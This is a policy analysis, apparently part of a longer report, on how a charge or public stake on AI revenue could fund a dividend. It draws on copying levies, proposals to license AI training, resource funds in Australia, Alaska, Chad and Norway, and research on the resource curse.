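The French levy is fairly easy to collect because smartphones bring in about 75% of it and tablets another 10% to 12%, according to minutes published by the Ministère de la Culture. Copie France, the body that collects it, deals with a limited number of manufacturers, but it also has to pursue many importers and online sellers.

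Phone sales are only a proxy for copying, however. French record companies' income from the levy fell by 11% in 2025, mainly because people bought fewer smartphones, as Creative Industries News' *SCPP collected €85.5m in neighbouring rights in 2025* (2026) reports. That fall is not evidence that people copied less music. Revenue can also fall when the proxy goes out of date. Canada's levy, which Chan and colleagues took as a model for paying artists, covers blank discs but not phones, and its revenue fell from C$38 million in 2004 to less than C$3 million in 2016, according to the collective that administers it.

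A levy on equipment also charges people who do no copying. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that countries cannot apply the levy indiscriminately to equipment that businesses buy for work. French companies can therefore claim refunds, and according to the ministry's minutes, the growing number of claims occupies much of Copie France's team.

Rights holders in France want to add desktop and laptop computers to the levy and to count copies that people keep in the cloud. This would raise about €100 million more a year, a 40% increase, according to *Smartphones, PC… la taxe Copie privée pourrait augmenter de 100 millions d'euros* (Rees, 2026). *Vos prochains smartphones, tablettes et ordinateurs devraient coûter bien plus cher* (Musset, 2026) reports that manufacturers are angry at the plan, which could take effect in 2027.

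A commission sets the French rates from surveys of what people copy and an agreed value for each copy. Rights holders have half of its seats, while manufacturers and consumers have a quarter each. In March 2026 the manufacturers proposed their own values, according to the Ministère de la Culture (2026), and Copie France was negotiating with some of them to exempt certain kinds of computer.

Poland extended its levy to smartphones, laptops and drives on 13 November 2026. iMagazine's *Opłata reprograficzna na smartfony i laptopy weszła w życie. Ile realnie dopłacimy?* (2026) calls the levy's 32-gigabyte memory threshold absurd. The national ombudsman had questioned the levy beforehand, but the culture ministry saw no reason to change the rules, according to Telepolis' *Będzie podatek od smartfonów. Rząd jest nieugięty*.

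A per-word fee on AI would also be a proxy, because it would measure how much customers use a model, not how much public writing went into it. The companies paying it would probably contest every rate change.

### Dividing the money

No collecting society knows which songs people have copied onto their phones, so GEMA distributes the levy money as a supplement to royalties its members earn in other ways, as its *Statutory remuneration rights (GVA)* explains. If the supplement were 2%, a songwriter with €10,000 in streaming royalties would receive €200 more, and one with €100 would receive €2 more. GEMA's payment for 2023 did not reach members until April 2025.

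French law requires collecting societies to spend a quarter of the levy on cultural projects such as festivals and training for artists. On €250 million, that is €62.5 million. For music, authors receive half of the rest, and performers and producers receive a quarter each. If France paid out the whole levy as a dividend instead, each resident would get about €3.60 a year.

GEMA's method would be hard to copy for the open web. A songwriter's other royalties are a rough guide to how often people copy her songs, but most people who write on the web have never earned a royalty, so a supplement to existing royalties would go mostly to professional authors and their publishers. Officials could pay by page views instead, but page views don't measure how much a page is used in training, and paying for them would reward the worthless text that Raghavan and Schneier feared.

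At least half of the Cali Fund's money should go to the needs that Indigenous peoples and local communities identify for themselves, and the rest should go mainly to developing countries for conservation and research. The fund doesn't try to pay individuals. Its rules list the geographical origin of the genetic data as one possible basis for dividing the money, but state that records of origin are often incomplete.

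Makowska-Curran calculated that if origin alone decided the shares, a group of mostly rich Western countries would receive 47.8% of the money and African countries 6.4%, although the fund exists to help poorer countries with rich wildlife. The 2026 draft gives origin no weight in early payouts. It would divide the countries' half 70% by an index of biodiversity, 20% equally and 10% by national income, with poorer countries receiving more. If the total were $150 million, those portions would be $52.5 million, $15 million and $7.5 million.

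A fund for web text would face the same choice. Paying by origin would favour the countries that put the most text online, which are mostly rich. Paying by need would help poorer people more, but it would be aid, and supporters could no longer describe it as a return on what each country contributed.

### Licences for AI training

India has gone furthest towards a levy on AI training. In December 2025 a committee of its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper that proposed a compulsory licence. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and owners could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a percentage of their models' worldwide revenue once they began selling them. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and a new central body would collect the money and pass it to collecting societies. Owners who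 belonged to no society could register their works and claim a share. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and asked for an exception that would let developers train without paying.

The weak point is the choice of which revenue to charge. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion worldwide, including $200 million in India. A 1% charge on worldwide revenue would cost it $200 million, equal to all its Indian sales, and it might leave the country. A 1% charge on Indian revenue alone would avoid this but raise only $2 million.

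| Place | Plan | Status |
|---|---|---|
| India | Compulsory licence, with a royalty on revenue | Committee proposal, December 2025 |
| Brazil | Developers pay the owners of works they train on | Bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the lower house |
| Spain | Collecting societies license works for training, including those of non-members who don't object | Draft decree, withdrawn in January 2025 |
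| Germany | 10% charge on large online platforms, whether or not they train AI | Idea that the culture minister floated in May 2025 |
| European Union | Fair payment for training | Non-binding resolution of the European Parliament, early 2026 |

Spain's government withdrew its payment plan after protests from creators, many of whom wanted the right to refuse the use of their work. The European Parliament rejected a single licence that would let developers train on everything for a flat fee. EU law requires no payment for training on lawfully accessed works whose owners have not reserved their rights. GEMA has offered AI companies a licence for 30% of their net revenue, but no law obliges them to accept it.

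European lawmakers took away copyright owners' right to forbid private copying and compensated them through levies. India's plan would make the same exchange for AI training. In the United States, a finding that training is fair use would leave owners with no right to forbid it, and so nothing to exchange for compensation. These schemes also pay copyright owners, so they offer little precedent for a dividend to everyone.

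AI would be easier to charge than genetics in one respect, because developers of large language models can hardly deny that they trained on the web. A drug company can argue that a public sequence played no part in its product, and the parties to the convention have yet to agree on what counts as use. But open models would be harder to charge than phones, because people can download them without going through an importer or a shop that keeps invoices.

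## How resource funds have been captured or protected

A charge on AI would raise a lot of money, and both the companies that pay it and the politicians who spend it would have reason to change its terms. Capture means bending a tax, fund or regulator to serve an industry, a government or another narrow group. In oil and mining countries, it has happened both when lawmakers set the charge and when officials spent the money. A state that owns part of an industry may also regulate it too leniently.

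### Australia's mining tax

On May 2, 2010, the Australian government announced a Resource Super Profits Tax, which would take 40% of mining profits above a normal return. According to Business News' *Lobbyists pitched industry view against gov't*, the government hoped to raise A$12 billion in two years, and the announcement surprised the industry. The government also funded advertisements arguing that mining companies paid too little for the country's minerals.

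The mining industry spent a little over A$22 million in six weeks campaigning against the proposed tax. London Mining Network's *HOW much does it cost to bring down a prime minister?* (2011) attributes A$17.2 million of this to the Minerals Council of Australia, which spent it mainly on television, and A$4.2 million to the mining company BHP. The Minerals Council said the tax would have "shelved projects" and discouraged investment, according to B&T's *Mining Companies Bankroll New Ad Campaign Linking Taxes To Public Services*. In late June the governing Labor Party replaced Prime Minister Kevin Rudd with Julia Gillard. The tax had hurt Rudd badly, though he also had other problems, including an abandoned climate plan.

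Gillard agreed a weaker version with the three largest mining companies. The Minerals Resource Rent Tax began in July 2012, covered mainly iron ore and coal, and had an effective rate of 22.5%. *Bills Digest no. 27 2013–14* (Dale, Swoboda and colleagues, 2013), a briefing for Australia's parliament, explains how the tax's allowances favoured large, established companies. A company could subtract an allowance for investments it had made before the tax existed, and then the royalties it had paid to a state government.

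Suppose an old mine and a new one each make A$200 million of taxable profit before allowances and pay A$30 million in state royalties. At 22.5%, the new mine's federal tax is A$45 million, and it owes A$15 million after subtracting royalties. The old mine has a A$70 million allowance, so it is taxed on A$130 million. Its tax is A$29.25 million, which is less than its royalties, so it owes nothing. Because royalties were subtracted from the federal tax, a state could also raise its royalties at the federal government's expense.

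Engineering News' *MRRT repeal to help attract mining investment, says Finance Minister* reports that the five-year revenue forecast fell from A$49.5 billion for Rudd's tax to A$26.5 billion for Gillard's. The difference is about 1,000 times what the industry spent on its campaign. Gillard's tax raised about A$300 million over its first two years, from fewer than 20 taxpayers, according to Cormann and Hockey's *Repeal of the Minerals Resource Rent Tax* (2014). More than 125 other mining companies filed the paperwork and paid nothing. *Australia’s mining tax expected revenue continues to disappoint* reports that BHP, Rio Tinto and Fortescue made a combined profit of A$16.1 billion in the second half of 2013, but only BHP owed any of the tax.

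Lobbying does not explain all of the shortfall. Labor senators who opposed the repeal argued that receipts were low because companies were still building mines. In late 2013 the government itself estimated that repeal would cost A$3.3 billion by mid-2017, so officials expected receipts to grow.

Based on the early forecasts, Labor had promised benefits that included pension contributions for low earners. Parliament repealed the tax in September 2014, and the same bill cut these benefits. By the bill's own figures, the cuts were worth about four times the revenue the government gave up.

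Under an AI rent tax, companies would likewise ask to deduct the value of data centres and models they built before the law passed, which would help the largest developers most. A government that promised a dividend from forecast revenue could end up, as Labor did, with popular payments it could not fund.

### Alaska's dividend

In 1969 Alaska earned $900 million from a single sale of oil leases, and many residents later thought the state had spent it too quickly. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund, which must receive at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and lease income. The state may invest this principal but not spend it.

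Alaska needed a constitutional amendment to create its Permanent Fund because its constitution forbids lawmakers to earmark revenue. According to the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the constitution's drafters called earmarking "a fiscal evil" because they wanted the governor and legislature to decide on spending every year. The amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but left the use of the fund's earnings to ordinary law.

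Legislators created the dividend in 1980 and planned to pay more to people who had lived in Alaska longer. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this treated newcomers unequally, so the first payment, in 1982, was $1,000 for everyone. Since then a formula in state law has set aside 10.5% of the fund's net income over five years, or roughly half of an average year's income.

By 2016 oil prices had fallen sharply and Alaska had a large deficit. The legislature approved the $1.362 billion that the dividend formula required, which would have paid about $2,052 per resident (Lester, 2025, *The (Im)permanent Fund Dividend*). Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, and residents received $1,022 each. He said the cut was needed to preserve future dividends (Associated Press, 2017). Legislators needed a three-quarters majority to override him and did not hold a vote.

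Alaska state senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued over a veto of dividend money. The 1976 amendment sends the fund's income to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law", and they argued that this phrase let the legislature commit the income to dividends permanently. In 2017 the court disagreed, holding that the exception covers money entering the fund, not money leaving it. Every dividend therefore needs a yearly appropriation, which the governor can veto. Wielechowski warned that governors and legislators could now ignore the formula, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*.

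Alaska's legislators have repeatedly departed from the formula for the Permanent Fund dividend. In 2017 they paid $1,100 per resident, when the formula would have paid more than $2,300. The dividend reached $3,284 in 2022, including $662 for energy costs, and fell to $1,000 in 2025. For 2026 legislators set it at $1,000 plus $200 for energy, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

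The fund has kept growing. It now holds $91.9 billion and sent $3.8 billion to the state in its latest financial year, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely (Alaska News, *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state*, 2026). The 2026 payments total about $720 million, less than a fifth of what the fund sent to the state.

Elected officials made these cuts openly and spent the money on public services, so this is a mild form of capture. But the cuts favored high earners compared with an income tax, which Alaska does not have. The 2016 veto cost a family of four about $4,100 whatever its income. An income tax that raised the same amount would have cost low-income families much less.

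Nearly 84% of voters in Alaska's 1999 advisory vote opposed spending any of the Permanent Fund's earnings on government, although supporters of the spending had a much larger campaign budget. The state later cut the dividend anyway, but the principal cannot be spent unless voters amend the constitution again.

### Chad's agreement with the World Bank

Chad needed a 1,070-kilometre pipeline through Cameroon to export its oil, but private investors were wary of one of the world's poorest and most corrupt countries. In 2000, the World Bank agreed to support the $3.7 billion project on condition that Chad adopted a law on how to spend its oil revenue.

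The law required Chad's direct oil revenue to go into a London account that an independent body monitored, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. *Oil's Promise Still a Dream*, in the Los Angeles Times, lists the shares as 72% for fighting poverty through health, education and roads, 10% for a Future Generations Fund, and 13.5% for the government. Chad received its first oil money in 2003.

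In December 2005, with President Idriss Déby facing a rebellion in the east, Chad's parliament rewrote its oil revenue law. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *The Chadian experiment*, the changes made security a "priority sector" alongside health and education and let the government alter the list of priority sectors by decree. They also more than doubled the share available for other spending and abolished the Future Generations Fund, moving its $36 million to the general budget.

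The World Bank suspended about $124 million of aid to Chad and froze the oil account, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006). The Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, says Déby's government responded by threatening the oil companies. The government and the World Bank reached a new agreement later in 2006, and the World Bank left the project in 2008. By then, according to the Crisis Group, oil money had strengthened the army, which defeated the rebels in 2009.

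The World Bank had most influence before the pipeline was built. Once oil was flowing, it could only withhold money, and a president who feared losing a war was unlikely to give way to keep its aid. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009) concluded that the programme had failed to reduce poverty or improve governance, mainly because Chad's government had never been committed to it. It also found that health, education and other priorities received more money than they would have without the World Bank.

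### Norway's separate institutions

The Norwegian state owns part of its oil industry and also regulates it, and it gives these jobs to different bodies. The Ministry of Energy sets policy and awards licences. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate, a technical regulator, collects data on the fields and advises the ministry, while another agency supervises safety. Equinor, founded by the state in 1972 as Statoil and now 67% state-owned, produces oil and competes with private companies. A smaller state company, Petoro, manages the state's direct shares in oil fields but operates none of them.

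Part of this arrangement came from politicians' fear that Statoil, the state's own company, would become more powerful than the ministry. Statoil at first received at least half of every new licence, and its income grew very quickly. In 1985 politicians transferred much of its share of the fields to the state.

Norway's parliament created a separate resource fund in 1990. The state's net oil income goes into the fund, and parliament decides each year how much to spend through the ordinary budget. The central bank manages the investments under rules set by the Ministry of Finance. The fund may invest only abroad, which prevents ministers from using it to rescue domestic companies, and it publishes its shareholdings. It manages well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 for each citizen, according to the magazine Prospect.

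Norway's fund has less legal protection than Alaska's, because a majority in parliament could change its rules. It has relied instead on agreement among the main political parties.

### Whether ownership weakens regulation

Sanders and Schneier use Norway as a warning about public stakes in AI companies. They argue that the holdings of Norway's fund in oil companies have not made those companies greener, and that the government's dependence on them has held back climate policy. They don't cite a specific decision as evidence.

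Prospect points out that Norway still promises to "not dismantle but develop" its fossil fuel industry and still licenses oil and gas projects in the Arctic. But Norway also introduced a carbon tax in 1991, earlier than almost any other country, and applied it to offshore oil production. In 2019 the government decided that its sovereign wealth fund should sell its shares in companies that only explore for and produce oil, though it justified this on financial grounds, because Norway already depended heavily on the oil price.

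The shares held by Norway's oil fund are an unlikely cause of the country's drilling policy. The fund cannot own Norwegian companies, and a small holding in Shell gives Norway little reason to open an Arctic field. Tax gives it a much stronger reason. When Equinor earns an extra $100 from oil off Norway, the state takes $78 in tax and owns 67% of the remaining $22, so it gains about $93 in all. It would still receive the $78 if it sold all its Equinor shares.

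The conflict therefore comes from depending on an industry's income, whether through taxes or shares. The energy tax that Sanders and Schneier prefer would give the U.S. government more money for every new data centre. But shares would change the government's financial interest more in the United States than they do in Norway, because the U.S. profits tax is only 21%. On an extra $100 of profit, Washington would receive $21 without a stake, about $25 with a 5% stake and about $61 with a 50% stake. A safety rule that reduced AI companies' profits by $10 billion would cost the government $2.1 billion, $2.5 billion or $6.1 billion, respectively.

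Wilkins and Tucker argue that public stakes in companies such as Volkswagen and Renault have limited the movement of jobs abroad. But public ownership did not stop Volkswagen from cheating on emissions tests, even though the German state of Lower Saxony held a fifth of the votes throughout those years.

### Washington's stake in Intel

The U.S. government has owned part of Intel since August 2025. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents, first reported by WIRED, that show how the government got its shares. David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He also advised Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers.

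The government released $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won and took about 10% of the company in return. The board's minutes described the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later. A shareholder is suing them, alleging that they gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on December 10, 2026.

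Intel has since gained important customers. In June 2026 Trump announced that Apple would work with Intel to design and make chips in the United States (Mion 2026, *Apple to work with Intel on US chip design and production*). The following month, iClarified's *Apple's Plan to Use Intel for Chip Production* (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the plan followed White House pressure during talks about chip tariffs. Long's *强力施压苹果、英伟达*, a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that Apple wanted to avoid a 100% tariff on imported chips, and that Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked Apple's chief executive to use Intel's factories. Intel's chief executive now visits Washington about once a month to meet Commerce officials, and reports to Lutnick on customers and progress.

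This looks like the favouritism that critics of public stakes predict, but ownership may not have caused the pressure, because the tariff talks took place in the summer of 2025, at about the time the government was acquiring its shares. Officials say they want more chips made in the United States instead of Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, and they might have pressed Apple for that reason alone.

Ownership gives officials a second reason to favor Intel. Wilkins and Tucker's estimate of the stake's gain implies it was worth roughly $45 billion by July. A new customer that raised Intel's value by 10% would add about $4.5 billion to the public's holding. Helping a competing chipmaker in which the government owns no shares would bring no such gain.

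OpenAI's proposed 5% stake raises the same concern. Prospect suggests that Sam Altman may see the stake as cheap protection against regulation, or as a way to encourage a ban on Chinese models. No document shows that this is his motive. A ban would help OpenAI by removing many of the open models that keep its prices down. But the stake would bring the government only about $4 of each extra $100 of profit, so money alone would be a weak reason for it to impose a ban. The greater risk may be that a president who has announced a partnership with the industry wants it to succeed.

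### What protected the funds

Five features seem to have helped the funds in Alaska and Norway:

- **Fixed inflows.** Alaska's constitution sets the minimum share of oil revenue that goes into the fund. Chad's shares were in an ordinary law, and parliament rewrote it within about two years of the first oil payments.
- **Investment outside the industry and the reach of politicians.** Norway's fund invests abroad, and Alaska's seeks a good return instead of financing local projects.
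- **Published accounts.** Alaskans could compare the formula with the 2016 payment and see that the governor had cut it by half.
- **Legislative control.** A vote on spending stops a president or minister from emptying a fund alone. It offers little protection if legislators do what the president wants, as they did in Chad, or want the money themselves.
- **Citizens who notice cuts.** Almost every Alaskan lost about $1,000 in 2016. Chad's Future Generations Fund held less than $4 per person and had never paid anyone.

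Three cases cannot prove that these features determined whether a fund was captured or protected. Norway had a capable civil service before it found oil, and Chad was fighting a war. A country with strong institutions may find it easier to adopt good rules and keep them.

The table rates the Senate bill, OpenAI's offer, and Raghavan and Schneier's fee of $0.001 per generated word against the five features.

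| Feature | 50% voting stake | 5% donated stake | Fee per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed inflows | Partial: the law sets the share, but Congress can change it | Weak: each company chooses whether to give | Partial: the law sets the rate, but income varies with use |
| Outside investment | Weak: the fund starts with only AI shares | Weak: AI shares, unless managers sell them | Does not arise: the fund pays out its income every quarter |
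| Published accounts | Partial: officials must estimate the value of unlisted companies | Unknown: nobody has settled on a fund or account | Strong: officials can check word counts against customers' bills |
| Legislative control | Partial: Congress approves payments, but a commission votes the shares | Weak so far: OpenAI has been negotiating with the White House | Partial: Congress sets the fee, but the Commerce Department can raise it |
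| Citizens who notice cuts | Strong if Congress pays cash: up to about $1,000 a year | Weak: about $6 a year from OpenAI | Strong: a couple of hundred dollars a year, if the fee raises that much |

The 50% stake creates the most serious conflict of interest, because the government would collect most of any extra profit while deciding how strictly to regulate the companies. The majority party's leaders would also largely choose the stake's commission, which would cast the public's votes in those companies. Selling AI shares would reduce the conflict, but the public would lose the votes that came with them.

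A 5% stake would add much less to the government's financial interest, but few people would defend a payment of $6 a year. Officials could divert the income, or leave it in the general budget like the income from Trump's other stakes, without many voters noticing.

The fee does best on these measures, partly because it doesn't build up a large fund for politicians to spend. But it does give the government an interest in growth, since each extra trillion words would raise $1 billion. It is also the easiest of the three to campaign against, because a fee many times the price of the product would appear on customers' bills. Australia's mining companies defeated a tax on their profits in less than two months, even though they had no such bill to show voters.

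All three designs would rest on ordinary federal law or on an agreement with the companies. Protection like Alaska's would require an amendment to the U.S. Constitution, which needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Without one, a new majority could end the charge or redirect the money, as majorities did in Australia and Chad.

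## Whether AI revenue could cause a resource curse

Some economists think resource wealth can harm a country even when good rules stop politicians from stealing it. The resource curse is the claim that oil or mineral wealth tends to slow a country's growth or make its government worse. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, a royalty or public stake could have the same effect.

### Growth in resource-rich countries

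The best-known evidence comes from *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth* (Sachs and Warner, 1997), which compared countries' exports of farm products, minerals and fuels in 1970, as a share of national output, with their growth over the next twenty years. The average share was 16%. Among countries with the same starting income, those with a share 16 percentage points higher grew 1.51 percentage points a year more slowly, which would leave them about a quarter poorer after twenty years. The smallest effect in the paper's other tests was 0.62 points a year, which would leave a country about 12% poorer over the same period. The pattern held after accounting for trade policy, investment, the rule of law and export prices, and after excluding oil exporters.

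Their measure can make a country look rich in resources because the rest of its economy is weak. Suppose two countries each export $10 billion of copper. One also makes cars and software and has a national output of $200 billion, so copper exports are 5% of it. The other makes little else and has an output of $20 billion, so its share is 50%. Brunnschweiler and Bulte, in *The resource curse revisited and revised* (2008), separated dependence (the export share) from abundance (the value of resources in the ground). They found that dependence did not slow growth once they allowed for its causes, and that abundance went with faster growth. The Broker's *The resource curse hype* reverses the explanation, arguing that countries with bad institutions attract little investment, so they grow slowly and stay dependent on commodities.

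van der Ploeg and Poelhekke (2010), in *The Pungent Smell of "Red Herrings"*, found errors in this work too. The World Bank's figures for underground wealth mostly multiplied a country's current resource profits by 18.3, so they were hardly a separate measure of abundance. With estimates of actual reserves instead, van der Ploeg and Poelhekke found neither a curse nor a blessing on average. But they did find that resource exports make growth more erratic, which in turn slows it. In their estimates, a typical increase in dependence adds 0.43 points a year to growth directly and takes away 0.7 points through this instability. The net effect is negative in countries where unexpected swings in yearly growth exceed about 2.45 points. Bolivia is above that line and Norway below it, although both depend on resources to about the same degree. The direct gain is too uncertain to distinguish from zero,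 and reserves predict exports only weakly in this test, so the exact threshold deserves little trust.

Institutions may also explain why some countries suffer and others don't. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), took Sachs and Warner's data for 87 countries and added an index from 0 to 1 that combines ratings of the rule of law, the civil service, corruption, and the risk that a government will seize property or break contracts. They estimated the effect of resources on growth as

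−14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

For a country that scores 0.5, this comes to −6.64, so raising resource exports by 10 percentage points of national output would slow growth by about 0.66 points a year. The effect disappears at a score of 0.93. Only 15 of the 87 countries scored that high, including the United States, Canada, Norway and Australia. The result is weaker without the African countries and just misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

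In *Natural Resources and Economic Growth*, Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2016) combined 605 estimates from 43 studies. About 40% of the studies found that natural resources had a negative effect on growth, 40% found no effect and 20% found a positive one. After correcting for journals' preference for striking results and for differences in method, they judged the overall support for a resource curse to be weak. One of the main reasons the studies disagreed was that only some of them accounted for institutions.

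### Oil and democracy

The political version of the resource curse claim is that oil keeps dictators in power. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that most of the evidence compared oil states with other states, which differ in many ways besides oil. They instead followed individual countries over time, using data from as early as 1800. Countries did not become less democratic as they relied more on resources, and in many tests they became more democratic.

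Michael Ross, a political scientist who had helped to establish the claim, replied to Haber and Menaldo with Jørgen Juel Andersen in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They argued that a test starting in 1800 mixes two periods. Foreign companies kept most of the oil profit in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments took over the industry and began to collect the money. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil made a move to democracy less likely after that change but not before it.

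If this argument is right, the political harm begins when the state collects the money, as it would through a royalty or public stake. However, the evidence for it is about dictatorships that survived, and doesn't show that oil money turned established democracies into dictatorships.

### Exports and the exchange rate

Dutch disease is the decline of a country's other exports during a resource boom. The name comes from the Netherlands, where manufacturing struggled after the country began to export natural gas. Foreign buyers need the exporter's currency to pay for the gas, so the currency rises. If it rises by 20%, a factory that sells machines abroad must charge its customers 20% more or accept less money. The gas income also raises spending in shops and restaurants and on construction, and these businesses can then offer higher wages and draw workers away from the factory.

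Sachs and Warner found that resource-rich countries had slower growth in manufactured exports and larger service sectors relative to manufacturing. Their later article, *The curse of natural resources* (2001), adds that these countries tended to have high prices and to miss out on export-led growth. But a smaller manufacturing sector hurts growth only if factory work teaches skills that benefit the rest of the economy more than other work does, an assumption Sachs and Warner concede is somewhat speculative. Frankel (2026) also argues, in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, that the experience of the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support the idea that more oil and gas must mean less manufacturing.

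A country that sells a lot of AI or chips abroad could see its currency rise in the same way. The loss might matter less than with oil, because an AI industry employs engineers who can take their skills to other companies, while an oil field employs few people. The exports would cause this rise whether or not the government charged for them. A charge would add to the problem if the government spent the money at home and the companies would otherwise have invested it abroad. Norway avoids much of this by keeping its fund in foreign assets.

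AI could crowd out manufacturing more directly through electricity. In Britain, a factory that needs a new grid connection waits in the same queue as data centres.

### A budget that depends on AI shares

Suppose a government spends $1 trillion a year and funds $100 billion of that by drawing 5% from a $2 trillion fund of AI shares. If the shares fall by half, a 5% draw yields only $50 billion, and the government has to make up the other $50 billion by cutting spending, borrowing, or raising its other revenue by 5.6%. It could keep taking $100 billion a year, which is now 10% of the fund, but with a 5% return the fund would be empty in about 14 years.

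The gap would probably be larger, because other revenue would fall at the same time. If a further tenth of the budget came from taxes on AI companies' profits, their employees' pay and their shareholders' gains, and those taxes fell by 40%, the government would be short by $90 billion.

Oil and mining states face the same problem on a larger scale. The table's revenue shares for three of them come from *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025). The American row combines current federal revenue of about $5.2 trillion with the $350 billion a year that Sanders's fund might pay out.

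| Government | Source | Share of revenue | Gap if the source halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, with Sanders's fund | AI shares | 6% | 3% |
| The example above | AI shares | 10% | 5% |
| Norway | Oil and gas | 30% | 15% |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | Mining | About a third | About 17% |
| Saudi Arabia | Oil | 75% | About 38% |

Norway's budget does not feel its gap directly, because the oil money goes into the fund first.

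Ordinary taxes can create this dependence without any public stake. South Korea's corporate tax receipts fell from about 104 trillion won in 2022 to about 63 trillion in 2024, according to its finance ministry. A cut in the tax rate explains some of the fall, but much of it came from a slump in the memory chip market, and Samsung Electronics owed no corporate tax on its 2023 results. Demand from AI data centres has since reversed the slump. At a tax rate of 25%, SK Hynix's 2025 operating profit of 47 trillion won would yield about 12 trillion in tax, or roughly 3% of national tax revenue.

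California relies on income tax, and its highest earners pay much of it, often on shares they sell or receive as pay. In November 2025 the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state's lawmakers, linked strong receipts to enthusiasm about AI and warned that the stock market might not hold up. When the internet boom ended, California's income tax receipts fell by about a quarter in one year.

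In November 2025 Taiwan, whose economy depends heavily on chips, began paying every citizen a dividend of NT$10,000, about $320, after company profits and share trading had pushed tax revenue above forecast. The payment was a one-off, so a fall in chip profits would not deprive households of money they had come to expect.

The U.S. government is much less exposed. If Nvidia paid the full 21% federal corporate tax on its $120 billion profit, it would owe about $25 billion, or half a percent of federal revenue.

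### Fights over the money

A windfall can also lead people to compete for a share of it instead of doing productive work. In their model, Mehlum and colleagues have each entrepreneur choose between running a business and "grabbing", which covers lobbying, bribery and anything else that wins resource money. Let R be the resource money and P the total profit if every entrepreneur ran a business. Let λ be the amount of resource money that a business owner receives for every dollar a grabber receives. Nobody gains by becoming a grabber as long as λ is at least

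λ* = R / (R + P)

With $10 billion of resource money and $90 billion of business profit, the threshold λ* is 0.1, so grabbing doesn't pay if business owners get at least 10 cents for every dollar that grabbers get. If the resource money rises to $90 billion, the threshold rises to 50 cents. When business owners get less than the threshold, more resource money makes the country poorer, because each entrepreneur who gives up a business also reduces spending at the remaining businesses. The money may also weaken institutions, and Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?*, call the combination a double resource curse.

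On this reasoning, the size of AI revenue relative to other profits matters more than its absolute size. How a government distributes the money also matters. An equal dividend sets λ at 1, because everyone receives the same amount whether they lobby or work. Grants and contracts that officials award case by case would reward the people with the best connections. Even with a dividend, people would still lobby over the charge itself, as happened with Australia's mining tax, and over how much of the money to pay out.

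AI revenue is less likely than mineral revenue to lead to violence. Mehlum and colleagues cite research that found commodity exports to be the largest single influence on the risk of civil war. Rebels who capture a diamond mine can sell the stones, but to make money from a captured data centre they would still need electricity, technicians and paying customers, and the customers could move to another data centre within days.

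### The intelligence curse

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource, so it has less need to tax its citizens or listen to them. A reply in the online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* gives nineteenth-century Peru as an example. The government sold guano, seabird droppings used as fertiliser, and the income allowed it to abolish a tax in 1855. It borrowed heavily and never built a modern tax system.

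Drago and Laine apply this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most paid work better than people. They argue that states build schools, roads and fair courts largely because educated, secure people produce more and pay more tax, and that companies offer good pay because they need the workers. Once AI does the work more cheaply, companies have no reason to hire people, and states get their revenue from AI companies instead of from taxes on wages. A school then costs money and brings in no revenue. People also lose the power to strike, and might lose the power to revolt if machines replace soldiers and police.

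They expect this to be worse than the oil version because oil runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. They suggest that the curse is taking hold when a state's revenue looks like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or Congo. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The United States is a long way from failing this test, since most federal revenue still comes from labour. But the test is a poor one, because Norway would fail it despite treating its citizens well, and so would any country that taxed AI profits heavily to pay for a generous dividend.

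Drago and Laine acknowledge that oil states differ. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had a little over $8,000 of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut child deaths from 159 to 9 per thousand births. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026) uses the rentier argument to urge governments to tax tokens soon, but it overlooks this difference when it lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

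Drago and Laine cite research that attributes Oman's spending to its rulers' fear of revolt. They doubt that such fear would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and armed drones. They put more faith in strong democratic institutions and in AI that helps people work instead of replacing them. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* likewise recommends making AI available to everyone.

Critics can reasonably reply that governments also answer to voters, including those who no longer work. American retirees earn little, yet their pensions and health care are among the largest items in the federal budget. Drago and Laine do count votes as a source of power, and they cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. That finding supports the critics for countries such as the United States, which also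 already have schools and pensions. Taking these away is harder than never providing them.

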